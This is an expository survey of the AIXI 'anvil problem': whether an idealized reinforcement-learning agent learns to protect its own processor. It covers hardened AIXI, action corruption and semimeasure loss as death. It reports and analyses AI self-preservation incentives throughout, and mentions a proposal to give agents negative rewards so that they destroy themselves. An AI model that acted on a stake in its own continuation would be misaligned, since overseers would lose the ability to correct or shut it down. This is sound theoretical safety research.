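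This does not make the agent careful, although it seems to support Cyan's position. In a model that does not depend on the agent's choices, every action has the same expected reward, so AIXI's choice is determined by the other models, however little weight they have. Christiano expects many of these to be strange, such as one in which a particular string of output bits earns a huge reward. If the agent relies instead on the model in which its choices always appear on the wire, it has no reason to care about the computer that produces them.

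Wyeth disagrees with this picture in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025). AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as an extra input, so they don't have to explain where the actions come from. As long as the movements AIXI sees its body make match its record of its choices, that record explains the movements perfectly, and more simply than any account of the hardware could. He also thinks that models in which the agent's actions don't matter would cancel out. Although Wyeth is defending AIXI, his argument supports Bensinger on the question of length. If the agent's choices are the simplest explanation of what its arms do, the shortest useful program contains an exception, at least until something makes the arms do what the agent didn't choose.

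However, the exception may be narrow. In Christiano's model it covers only the signal on the output wire, and physics still governs the camera, the motors and everything else. If an anvil crushes the camera and motors, the input goes blank and the output wire leads nowhere, with or without the exception. A robot that has learned from broken arms and cameras therefore has good reason to avoid an anvil wide enough to flatten it. It has much less reason to avoid opening its own case and removing the processor for spare parts, because it expects its choices to reach the motors even without the processor.

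That conclusion depends on where a program puts the agent's choices into the simulated world. If they enter at the motor cable, the processor looks like idle machinery that uses electricity. If they enter inside the processor, physics must carry them to the motors, so a blow to the processor stops them. Damage to motors and cameras does not favour either version, but a look inside the case might. Christiano suggests that if a computable approximation of AIXI can see even one physical cause of its output signal, it gains little from assuming that the signal comes from outside physics. Seeing such a cause may also bring back the despair in his title, because the agent's choices have no role in a model that explains the signal entirely by physics.

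### One agent on several machines

Damage to an agent's arms is poor evidence about damage to its computer. itaibn0 proposed a case in which the agent gets evidence about the destruction of computers and survives. A single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Its observation at each step combines what all the machines sense, with a blank for any machine that isn't working. If a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. itaibn0 asked whether such an agent would still be irrational about the destruction of all its machines.

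Suppose an agent has five machines of the same kind in five cities, and accidents destroy three. Each time, the agent stopped receiving input from a city when the machine there stopped working. The same rule predicts that the agent will receive no input at all if the last two machines stop working. A program that treats the fifth machine differently would need extra code to single it out, so Cyan's argument about program length is more convincing here than for a single computer. itaibn0's reply to Cyan is also weaker, because the agent's inputs come from all five machines.

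lmm, another commenter, accepted that the agent would learn this much but wondered why it would care. It would find that destroying a certain building in New York makes New York look black and its motors there stop, while other evidence shows the city carrying on as usual. Why should a black picture of one city make the agent expect to achieve less? Perhaps it would notice that it does better in cities where the building still stands, but then it would be treating the building as a helpful ally and not as itself.

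itaibn0 made two points in reply. If losing machines really didn't make the agent's goals harder to achieve, even an agent that understood its place in the world would have no reason to protect them. And the agent has much finer control over its own machines than over an ally, because what they do matches its output exactly. If an ally passed on only true information and carried out every request, the agent should indeed protect it as it protects its own parts. This seems a sufficient answer. For AIXI the gap that worries lmm is smaller still, because its only goal is reward, and the reward has fallen with every machine it lost.

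The example has limits, some of which itaibn0 admitted. The agent might still cut the cables between its machines, which would leave more than one agent. Such cases were left out because it was no longer clear what each agent could learn. Also, the surviving machines have kept the agent's computation going each time, so it has only seen the effects of losing sensors and motors in one place. That is enough for it to avoid destroying the last machine, but it has learned nothing about a fault that harms only its reasoning and leaves every camera and motor working.

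### Watching a similar machine break

An agent with only one machine could learn from another agent's. The commenter matheist suggested putting an AIXI-type agent in front of a mirror, letting it move its arms, and having a smiley face light up whenever it gets a reward. If it then met an identical agent, it might recognise it to some extent. The commenter cromulented replied that this would teach the agent nothing about death, because if an anvil destroys one twin, the other keeps receiving inputs, and the sight of the wreck is "just a new input, no different in kind than any other."

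So matheist changed the experiment to one in which several copies of AIXItl share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can read the others' observations and rewards through a socket. Perhaps after years, one copy finds that the shortest program for all this data computes that copy's inputs in the same way as the others'. Then someone drops an anvil on one of the machines, and the others plug in and read garbage. An agent with that program would conclude that an anvil would do the same to its own observations and rewards, and it would avoid anvils.

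The sockets resolve most of cromulented's objection, because the survivors see what an anvil does to a stream of observations and rewards like their own. They do not see a stream end, but they don't need to if a permanent blank is equivalent to no input. However, garbage from a crushed machine could teach them the wrong lesson. If its reward line produces random numbers between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and an agent that normally receives 0.3 would learn that anvils increase its reward. The engineers should make sure that a dead line reads as zero.

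Bensinger thinks the difficulty goes deeper. His character says, "I think of myself as one mind among many." He can watch other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes him. To learn what a new hallucinogen would do to him, he can study the brains of people who have taken it. AIXI can make the same predictions about those people, but it can't count itself as one of them, because neither AIXI nor AIXItl fits into its own hypothesis class. Two identical agents of either kind could therefore never fully understand each other, or learn anything directly about their own computations from the other's.

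The argument from size doesn't fully support his conclusion. A participant in the discussion of *AIXI and Existential Despair* pointed out that people can't simulate themselves or each other either, yet they still learn that human behaviour follows from physical law. AIXItl's hypothesis class could include a model of a twin that is incomplete but good enough to predict what happens when an anvil hits the twin.

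The exclusion of twins also comes from AIXI's usual definition, and other definitions remove it. Wyeth and Hutter describe reflective AIXI, a version developed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its hypotheses can use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that use the same device. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can include one that contains its twin. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

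*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work and adds a reason for such an agent to expect twins to be alike. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, because much of the same code describes both. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours worlds in which similar agents behave similarly. This resembles the inference that Bensinger thought impossible, but the agents in this framework lack the dualism he was attacking, because they predict their own actions along with their percepts as part of a single universe. The framework is mainly about cooperation between agents and has not been used to test whether they avoid anvils.

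An agent may avoid self-destruction without making this inference. The commenter dankane imagined that AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs nearly always match its own. AIXI suspects that its effects on the world come from BRAIN, and it would not test this by dropping an anvil on BRAIN, because it would lose a great deal if the suspicion were true. Bensinger found the scenario reasonable but objected that BRAIN would never be more than a tool to AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and that people are much more careful when they experiment on something they think is themselves. dankane replied that AIXI would expect the loss of BRAIN to stop its outputs from affecting its inputs, and that this was reason enough to be careful.

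Dankane has the better argument about anvils. A diver can look after an air hose without thinking of it as part of the body. Similarly, AIXI could learn from watching similar machines break that all its rewards depend on one machine, and it would then have as much reason to protect that machine as to protect the rewards.

Bensinger's objection is more convincing for damage that affects judgement. Suppose a fault in one chip leaves AIXI's twin able to see and move but makes it choose badly. A person who saw this would worry about making the same bad choices. AIXI can learn that the fault ruined its twin's decisions, but when it plans, it still assumes that its own later choices will be the best available. It can conclude at most that a similar fault in its own hardware might make its body do something other than what it chose.

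## Harmless interference with the agent's own actions

An agent that has only broken arms and cameras to learn from can still believe that its choices reach the motor cable from outside physics. Engineers can test that belief by making the arm do something the agent did not choose, for example by holding a weak magnet against the processor for a minute. If the agent learns from this that its choices have to pass through the processor, it has its first evidence about what dropping an anvil on the processor would do. Wyeth worked out this reply in 2024, after a long disagreement with Hutter about whether AIXI could learn this.

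### What a camera can show

Hutter replies that AIXI will model its hardware by watching itself through a camera, which requires no magnet. AIXI does not try to explain its own actions, but it must predict what the camera shows after each one. Suppose it chooses "close the gripper" a thousand times. The gripper usually closes, but it closes slowly when the battery is low and not at all when the cable has come loose. The shortest program that reproduces those images will probably model the gripper, motor, battery and cable, so AIXI learns a good deal about its body from ordinary use.

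But the agent can't tell from these images, just as it can't from broken arms, whether its choices enter the world at the motor cable or inside the processor. Xia proposes to solve this with a scanner that reports the state of each of the agent's transistors, so that the agent can learn how its computations match its circuits. Bensinger answers that even if AIXI could predict the scanner's output, it would remain confident that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories. Wyeth partly agrees. He suspects that even his modified agent can learn about its own place in the world only from disturbances that change how well it performs, and not from merely seeing computers.

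People also learned about their brains partly from interference with them. An electrode in the brain changes what a person does, and from this we can infer that thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether the same experiment would teach AIXI that its own thinking is physical, and eventually found that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

### Two ways to go on after a corrupted action

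AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward, counted from the first step. This definition determines what AIXI does after every history that its own choices could lead to, but not what it does after an off-policy history, which contains an action AIXI would never have chosen. Such a history adds nothing to the policy's expected reward. The gap doesn't matter as long as nobody touches the processor. But action corruption, in which physical interference makes the body carry out a different action from the chosen one, produces off-policy histories.

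The obvious way to fill the gap is to have AIXI accept the recorded actions as its own and do its best from there. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a dumb friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person can learn from the friend's bad moves how the game responds to them, but gets no evidence that the controller is faulty.

The other way, which Wyeth devised with Hutter, is to ignore the recorded actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the resulting agent hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It remembers its percepts, and at every step it works out again what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If $e_t$ is the percept at step *t* and $a^*_t$ the recomputed action, then

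$$a^*_t \;=\; \pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*_1 e_1\, a^*_2 e_2 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\big)$$

The agent can compute its first action without any history. That action and the first percept determine the second action, and so on, so by step 1,000 the agent has recomputed 999 earlier actions. AIXI must break ties by a fixed rule, or the same percepts could lead to different actions. The agent then acts as ordinary AIXI would if the recomputed actions were the ones in its history. When it recomputes "left" and its camera shows the arm going right, it can only explain the mismatch by something in the environment.

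### A magnet beside the processor

In an invented example, a robot arm drops parts into a left or a right bin, and a lamp shows which bin is correct. The correct bin earns 0.5 and the wrong one 0. Occasionally an engineer holds a magnet against the processor, which swaps "left" and "right" before the command reaches the motor or the agent's log. If the lamp shows left while the magnet is in place and AIXI chooses left, the log records right, the camera shows the arm going right, and the reward is 0.

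Ordinary AIXI sees nothing odd in this. It already knew that the wrong bin earns 0, and its log shows that it picked the wrong bin. It still expects 0.5 for the next part with the magnet in place, because it plans to choose correctly. If someone offers it an extra 0.1 per step to work beside the magnet, it expects 0.6 and accepts. It then earns 0.1 at every step but continues to expect 0.6, however many times it fails. Wyeth describes a more serious case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips the robot's bits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to "just behave properly" this time.

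Hardened AIXI has "left" in its recomputed history but a picture of the arm going right. Two hypotheses could explain this. In the first, the arm obeys except for a random misfire about once in 1,024 steps. In the second, the magnet reverses left and right, which takes a program 40 bits longer. Each reversal multiplies the odds in favour of the magnet hypothesis by about 1,024, or ten bits. The two hypotheses are therefore about equally likely after four reversals, and a fifth favours the magnet hypothesis by about 1,024 to 1. The agent can then accept the offer and profit from it by choosing "right" whenever it wants the arm to go left.

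A disturbance that the agent can undo gives it no reason to avoid magnets. To give it one, the engineers need a disturbance it can't undo, such as a stronger magnet that makes the arm move at random. The average reward then drops to 0.25 whatever the agent chooses, and the extra 0.1 doesn't make up for the loss.

If the magnet had disturbed only the motor cable, after the log had stored the choice, ordinary AIXI would also have learned that choosing left near a magnet moves the arm right. This would be a fact about the environment like any other, though it would concern cables rather than the agent's calculation. When the magnet disturbs the calculation itself, the hardware contains no correct choice for the log to store, and the agent can recover it only by recomputing.

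The same point applies to a suggestion made in the discussion under Bensinger's dialogue by dankane, the commenter who imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, with outputs like its own. AIXI might test the connection, dankane thought, by making a trivial change to BRAIN so that the outputs differed when nothing was at stake. That would be a good experiment for hardened AIXI. For ordinary AIXI, a change to the processor would probably change the log along with the arm, so the outputs would still seem to agree.

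### What the theorem proves

Wyeth's formal result needs two definitions. The corruption function *f* gives the probability that the body carries out action $a'$ when the agent chose action $a$, given what the body has done and what the agent has perceived so far. With the magnet in place, *f* gives "right" a probability of 1 when the agent chooses "left". Without it, *f* leaves every choice alone. The corrupted environment $\mu_f$ is the outside world $\mu$ with this corruption built into it:

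$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},\, a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

The left side is the probability of the percepts $e_{1:t}$ if the agent chooses the actions $a_{1:t}$. It equals the probability that *f* turns those choices into a given sequence of actions, times the probability that the world responds to that sequence with those percepts, summed over every sequence the body might carry out. The result is an ordinary environment that takes in actions and returns percepts. If $\mu$ and *f* are both computable, then $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class.

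According to the theorem, hardened AIXI acting in $\mu$ under corruption *f* produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as AIXI acting in $\mu_f$. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two also have the same expected reward:

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}} \;=\; V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The proof considers an arbitrary sequence of percepts. Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on percepts, so along this sequence it is certain to choose $a^*_1, a^*_2$ and so on. The probability that the body then carries out some sequence $a'$ and the world responds with these percepts is a product of terms from *f* and terms from $\mu$. Summing over every possible $a'$ gives, by definition, $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$. AIXI in $\mu_f$ makes the same choices along the same percepts, so it receives them with the same probability. The argument fails for ordinary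 AIXI because its choices also depend on the log, which the corruption has altered. The only fact about AIXI that the proof uses is that it is deterministic, so designers could harden any other deterministic agent in the same way.

Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" here means that the agent does as well as AIXI would if the hazard were an ordinary part of the environment, and AIXI can do badly in environments with hazards. If $\mu_f$ contains an anvil that ends all reward, hardened AIXI drops it exactly as often as AIXI would in $\mu_f$, and the theorem does not limit how often that happens. Hardening still helps, because a blow to the processor is now the same kind of danger as a cliff, whereas before no hypothesis could describe it as a loss of control.

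### From a magnet to an anvil

The rest of Wyeth's case is informal. Magnets, heat and stray voltages disturb a processor in many different ways, and a program that lists them all is long. A program that already contains the physics of the outside world needs only a description of the circuits to predict them. Tampering should therefore shift weight towards environments in which *f* follows from physics. A program for such an environment can also predict that if an anvil crushes the processor, the arm will never again do what the agent chooses, and reward may be zero forever. Hardened AIXI then has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone. It still cannot represent its choices as products of the processor, but it has learned that the processor carries those choices into the world and can break.

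The argument depends on four premises.

- Engineers tamper with the processor before the agent has powerful motors, and they know which kinds of tampering are safe. Wyeth likens this to the guidance that parents give a child.
- The agent can see what its body does. Wyeth assumes a faithful image of every action among the percepts, as if the agent stood in front of a mirror. Without one, it has to infer the corruption from its effects on other observations and on reward.
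- The agent recomputes its old choices exactly, from an undamaged memory of its percepts. A real machine could only approximate AIXI. If it later got more computing power, it might recompute its old choices, find better ones, and treat its former mistakes as corruption. Wyeth thinks such an agent might conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption, but he has not been able to prove this.
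- The agent infers permanent corruption from temporary corruption.

Part of Bensinger's complaint still holds because hardened AIXI needs undamaged memory. The function *f* alters only actions, not memories. If a magnet changed the stored camera images, hardened AIXI would recompute its choices from false percepts, and nothing in its definition would lead it to doubt them.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Every disturbance so far has ended when the engineer took the magnet away, so an agent that only counts recoveries will expect to recover from the anvil too, as with repaired motors. An agent that has learned the physics will expect crushed circuits to stay crushed. But a rival program also fits the evidence. It follows physics for mild disturbances and gives the agent back its control once the processor is completely destroyed.

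Engineers could weaken the rival program by permanently burning out one circuit in the processor, so that the arm can never turn left again. This would refute the rule that control always returns. Unlike a broken arm, it would also give the agent evidence about damage to the processor itself. The agent would still have to extrapolate from one dead circuit to a dead computer, but that is a smaller step than extrapolating from a passing magnet.

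### Choices that seem to have no effect

Tampering could also lead the agent to overgeneralize. The processor computes the arm's movements whether or not a magnet is nearby. An agent that has worked this out for the disturbed steps might extend it to all steps and conclude that physics, not its choices, determines everything its body does. This is the despair that Christiano described, and it would not make the agent protect its hardware. *AIXI and Existential Despair* adds that uncertainty doesn't help, because if the agent is divided between this model and one in which its choices control the output wire by magic, only the magical model affects its behaviour, and the processor doesn't matter in that model.

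Wyeth answers that the two models don't predict equally well. When nobody is tampering, the agent's choices are very hard to predict from physics, and no program in AIXI's hypothesis class contains the whole of AIXI. But the recomputed choices match what the arm does every time. So the hypothesis that the agent's choices control the arm gains weight on undisturbed steps, while physics predicts better on disturbed ones. The agent should therefore learn when it controls the arm and when it doesn't.

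How long the physical model keeps its advantage over the free-choice model depends on how well it predicts the agent's own actions. If the physical model gives the arm's actual movement a probability of 90% at each step, and the free-choice model gives it 100%, the physical model loses about 0.15 bits per step. Christiano supposed that it starts with an advantage of 10,000 bits, which would last for about 66,000 steps. If the agent could predict its own processor perfectly, the advantage would never run out.

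Christiano had considered an escape of this kind and did not trust it. An approximate version of AIXI can check the free-choice model at almost every step but has time to check the physical model at only a few, so it might penalise the physical model for every step it could not check. He thought a sensible reasoner would instead give some fixed probability to the physical model being exactly right, even though it could not run the model. People do the same when they accept that physics governs the brain without being able to calculate a single thought. If that probability were one in a million, the physical model would lose about 20 bits only once and would keep nearly all of its advantage.

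For computable agents, Christiano's argument seems stronger than Wyeth's, which is a problem for the magnet experiments. These experiments work by teaching the agent how its processor responds to physical causes. The more the agent learns about this, the better it can also predict its undisturbed choices, and the weaker Wyeth's answer becomes.

Wyeth also argues that AIXI gets its actions as a free input, so there is no 10,000-bit gap, and that models in which choices have no effect cancel out. Christiano accepts the second point, but thinks that strange models, such as one that rewards an arbitrary string of output, would then determine what the agent does. A commenter on his essay objected that for every program that adds a reward after a given string, an equally simple one subtracts it, so the two cancel. Christiano had already called such a cancellation possible but "outlandishly unlikely".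 If the gap is 10,000 bits, the strange models would have to cancel almost perfectly for the sensible model to determine the agent's actions, and it is hard to see why they would on an arbitrary universal machine.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can notice corruption by recomputing its old choices, or by predicting its own actions as it predicts everything else. With the second method, an agent that has misbehaved in three radioactive rooms could expect to misbehave in a fourth.

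Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter analysed, predicts its own actions most directly, using a single universal prior over both actions and percepts. AIXI-like choices are harder to compute than anything in the hypothesis class, so the agent may never learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Because hypotheses gain weight by predicting actions well, an adversarially chosen sequence of actions can favour hypotheses that are wrong about percepts. Joint AIXI can therefore fail even in a world where each percept copies the preceding action. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, and whether the rescaling that lets it learn deterministic environments would also work for random ones.

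Neither result helps with the anvil problem. The positive result, about rescaling, assumes that the percepts never stop. Making the probabilities add up to 1 also removes the semimeasure loss, the shortfall from 1 that some researchers interpret as a chance of death. Joint AIXI also assumes, as AIXI does, that it will take the best available action at every later step.

Self-AIXI drops that assumption. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave it one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It picks only its next action, and it values that action by predicting what it will actually do afterwards. In principle, it could learn that it acts badly in radioactive rooms and stay out of them. But the paper's theorems show only that, under a condition on how the agent values actions it would not take, its expected reward approaches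 AIXI's, by AIXI's own estimate. If AIXI would drop the anvil, these theorems give no reason to think that Self-AIXI would not.

The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, and the paper gives no example where this holds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI. These oracles are hypothetical devices that let agents reason about equally powerful agents. The paper compares Self-AIXI to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. The work makes self-prediction more coherent but does not address damage to the agent.

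*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, has no result about anvils either, although its agents also predict their own actions. An appendix sets aside the case in which the environment modifies an agent's policy, which is what an anvil does.

Of these proposals, Wyeth's from July 2025 comes closest to the anvil problem. His self-reflective AIXI combines joint prediction, a reflective oracle and planning one step ahead, and he designed it partly to cope with action corruption. In the bin example, it would keep selecting "left" when it wants the arm to go left, even though the magnet makes the arm go right. But it would notice that its actions near magnets tend to be wrong, predict that this will continue, and turn down the offer to work there. Like hardened AIXI, it would still have to generalize from temporary disturbances to a permanent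 one to avoid an anvil.

Wyeth showed that this agent learns the true value of its actions under corruption if certain conditions hold. One is that the corruption always leaves every action at least some fixed chance of happening. He calls his examples contrived, and this condition suits an agent that can destroy itself especially badly. If a fatal action has a 0.1% chance of happening at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 steps, however well it has learned. He also proposed a theorem that the agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly sure that it will keep following its own policy. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not normally take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

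One of Wyeth's examples, suggested by a researcher who goes by Diffractor, shows how self-prediction can make an agent too cautious. An excellent swimmer wants to reach the next island, and the best policy is to jump in and swim. Once in the water, though, the swimmer could choose to sink. An agent that has never jumped may not trust itself to swim, so it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. Planning every step in advance would remove this doubt, but an agent that plans that way cannot allow for corruption of its later choices. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable.

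## What surviving teaches the agent about the risk of death

From the start, some of AIXI's hypotheses allow for the possibility that its percepts will end, so the agent begins with an estimate of the chance that each step will be its last. Most of the anvil dispute has not been settled by proof, but theorems do show how this estimate changes as the agent survives.

### Programs that stop producing percepts

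Some of the programs in AIXI's hypothesis class stop producing percepts. One might produce 500 percepts and halt. Another might enter a loop after 500 percepts and run forever without further output. If a program uses random bits, it might produce a percept with probability 0.9 and get stuck with probability 0.1. Its probabilities for the next percept then add up to only 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is its semimeasure loss. (A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose parts may add up to less than the whole.) For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss is

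$$L_\nu(h a) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

where the sum runs over every percept $e$ that could come next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes such a hypothesis as a random sequence that may turn out to be finite or infinite.

Hutter had to include these programs because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will keep producing output. He did not include them to represent death. AIXI averages over all of them, so its own probabilities also add up to less than 1.

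Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the probability of death. Their reason is that a policy needs a new percept before it can choose a new action, so an agent that never receives another percept will never act again. Their definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because for each one there is a semimeasure with exactly matching shortfalls.

### Death as a permanent zero

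Martin and colleagues also proved that, for an agent like AIXI, the end of all percepts is equivalent to a permanent state of zero reward. They take any environment with some semimeasure loss and add a "death percept" whose probability equals the loss, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The death percept carries zero reward and repeats forever once it has appeared. It therefore adds nothing to the expected reward, and histories without it keep their original probabilities, so every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one.

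An agent whose percepts may end acts as if death had a reward of zero, although nobody programmed that value into it. Martin and colleagues conclude, much as Xia did, that an agent can reason about death effectively without explicitly representing it.

The result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. In Hutter's original definition, AIXI adds up the rewards to some distant step, weights the total by the probability that the history lasts that long, and then moves the step further and further away. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that this agent considers only futures in which it survives forever. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives almost no reward and lets the environment continue. The original AIXI picks the second, because it doesn't count a reward earned just before the end. If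 it faced a 10% risk of death at every step whatever it did, it would value all policies at zero and have no basis for choosing among them.

A later definition, which Martin and colleagues use, counts each reward at the step where it arrives. Leike and Hutter preferred it mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, treats the original version as a historical variant.

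### Why the sign of the rewards matters

Whether the agent avoids a death it knows about depends on the sign of its rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and so has nothing to learn. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

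The agent in the earlier cliff calculation earns 0.5 per step, which makes its future worth 50. Death is worth 0, so the agent stays away from the anvil. If an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent earns −0.5 per step and its future is worth −50. Death is still worth 0, so the agent drops the anvil on its computer as soon as it can.

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually treat subtracting a constant from every reward as harmless, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Leike and Hutter note that this holds only when an environment's probabilities add up to 1. If the agent's percepts can end, the subtraction lowers the value of living but not the value of death. When designers train an agent with pain, death can never look like a relief if the worst possible pain has a reward of zero. But if they use negative rewards for pain, an agent that expects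 more pain than pleasure from the rest of its life has a reason to destroy itself.

Designers can remove the dependence by adding a death state and choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues also suggest exploiting the dependence by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would have an incentive to destroy itself. Once capable enough, it might do so instead of improving itself into a threat to people. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

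### A gamble with known odds

Most dangers are uncertain, and the agent has to weigh the risk against the reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the environment ends before the reward is given. The reward at step *t* is weighted by $2^{-t}$, starting at *t* = 1.

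Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 reaches the reward at step *t* with probability $2^{-t}$, so its policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \;=\; 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) \;=\; \tfrac23$$

An agent that knows its probability of dying therefore plays safe. The semimeasure loss makes it give up reward to keep existing, which critics thought a Cartesian agent could not do. But AIXI does not know this probability and must estimate it from experience in which it has never died.

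### What each survived step teaches

Every hypothesis that includes a risk of death has a safe version, which rescales the probabilities of the possible percepts so that they add up to 1. The two versions give percepts the same relative probabilities and differ only in the probability that any percept will arrive. The agent therefore can't use a percept's content to distinguish them, only its arrival, which always favours the safe version.

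If the risky hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at a step and the agent survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that hypothesis against its twin by 0.9. After 20 such steps the odds are 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of their starting value. After 50 they are about 0.5%. An agent that began by thinking the twins equally likely now gives the risky one a probability of about 0.5%, even if the risk really was 10% at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds can never rise, since only the agent's death could raise them and the agent cannot learn from that.

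If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, provably tends to zero over time. This happens whether the environment is safe or dangerous.

These theorems are less damaging than they sound, because an agent is unlikely to survive a real risk long enough to become reckless about it. Imagine 1,000 robots in a world with a 10% risk of death per step and 1,000 in a safe one. After 50 steps, about five robots are left in the first world and all 1,000 in the second. By Bayes' rule, a surviving robot that doesn't know which world it is in should put the chance of the dangerous one at 5 in 1,005, or about 0.5%. The survivors in the dangerous world are badly wrong, but very few robots end up in their position. More generally, if a risk is real, an agent has at most one chance in 1,000 of surviving long enough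 for the odds it gives that risk to fall by a factor of 1,000.

The long-run theorem needs a similar qualification. With a constant risk of 10%, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so no agent reaches the limit. An agent can survive forever only if the risks it meets shrink towards zero, and then an estimate that tends to zero is correct.

The effect does more harm when somebody protects the agent without its knowledge. Suppose engineers let a robot drop anvils towards its own computer and catch each one with a net the robot cannot see. After 50 drops, a hypothesis that gives each drop a 10% chance of being fatal has lost 99.5% of its odds against an otherwise identical hypothesis that the drops are harmless. Because the net catches every anvil, the robot needs no luck to become this confident, and its confidence will be misplaced once the engineers remove the net.

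### The cliff the agent never jumps from

Surviving does not make an agent more confident that an action it avoids is safe. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is certain to keep the agent alive and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain to kill it. An agent that believes this never jumps. The hypothesis in which the jump is deadly and an otherwise identical hypothesis in which it is safe both predict with certainty that the agent will receive a percept after every step it does take, so survival favours neither. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." After a million steps, the agent is sure that it will live as long as it stays on its present course, but is as convinced as ever that the jump would kill it.

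The perilous environment shows how much depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the agent is unsure whether action 2 is dangerous. In the safe twin of that environment, always choosing action 2 is worth 2. If the agent gives the dangerous version a probability of *w*, then gambling is better than playing safe when

$$\tfrac23 w + 2(1-w) \;>\; 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w < \tfrac34$$

An agent that starts out 80% sure the danger is real plays safe forever, and its estimate stays at 80% because action 1 gives it no evidence. An agent that starts at 70% gambles. If it survives the first step, its estimate drops to about 54%, which gives it more reason to gamble again. If it survives ten steps, its estimate is about 0.2%, but if the danger is real, it had only one chance in 1,024 of getting that far. Nothing that happens to either agent while it is alive will make the second as cautious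 as the first, even though they started ten percentage points apart.

Experience can therefore preserve or reduce an agent's caution about a fatal action, but it can't create caution that has no basis in the prior. It can increase caution indirectly. Suppose an agent considers two theories of physics equally likely. In its prior, a fall from the cliff is 90% likely to be fatal if the first theory is true and 10% likely if the second is. By dropping stones, it learns that the first theory is true, and its estimate of the risk rises from 50% to 90%. But the 90% estimate was already in its prior, and the experiment only showed that it applied. Xia's lessons about broken motors and dead cameras would have to work the same way to make AIXI expect its percepts to end.

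### Does the missing probability mean death?

All this assumes that the shortfall is related to dying, which Wyeth and Hutter doubt. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, his short introduction to their paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. The doubt is reasonable, because the shortfall entered the theory through a limit on what algorithms can decide. A program that produces exactly a million percepts and then loops forever adds to the shortfall after the millionth percept, even if nothing threatens the agent at that point.

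Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. On this view, a program that stops producing percepts has stopped making predictions, but the world goes on, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history. The agent needs a rule for making decisions under this ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter study a worst-case rule, under which the agent values each policy as if all the missing probability went to the continuations with the lowest rewards. Another option, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which in effect ignores the programs that have stopped.

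In the perilous environment, where the safe policy is worth 1 in every case, these choices change what the agent does:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends and pays nothing more | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Anything may follow, so assume the lowest rewards | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Rescale the rest to add up to 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

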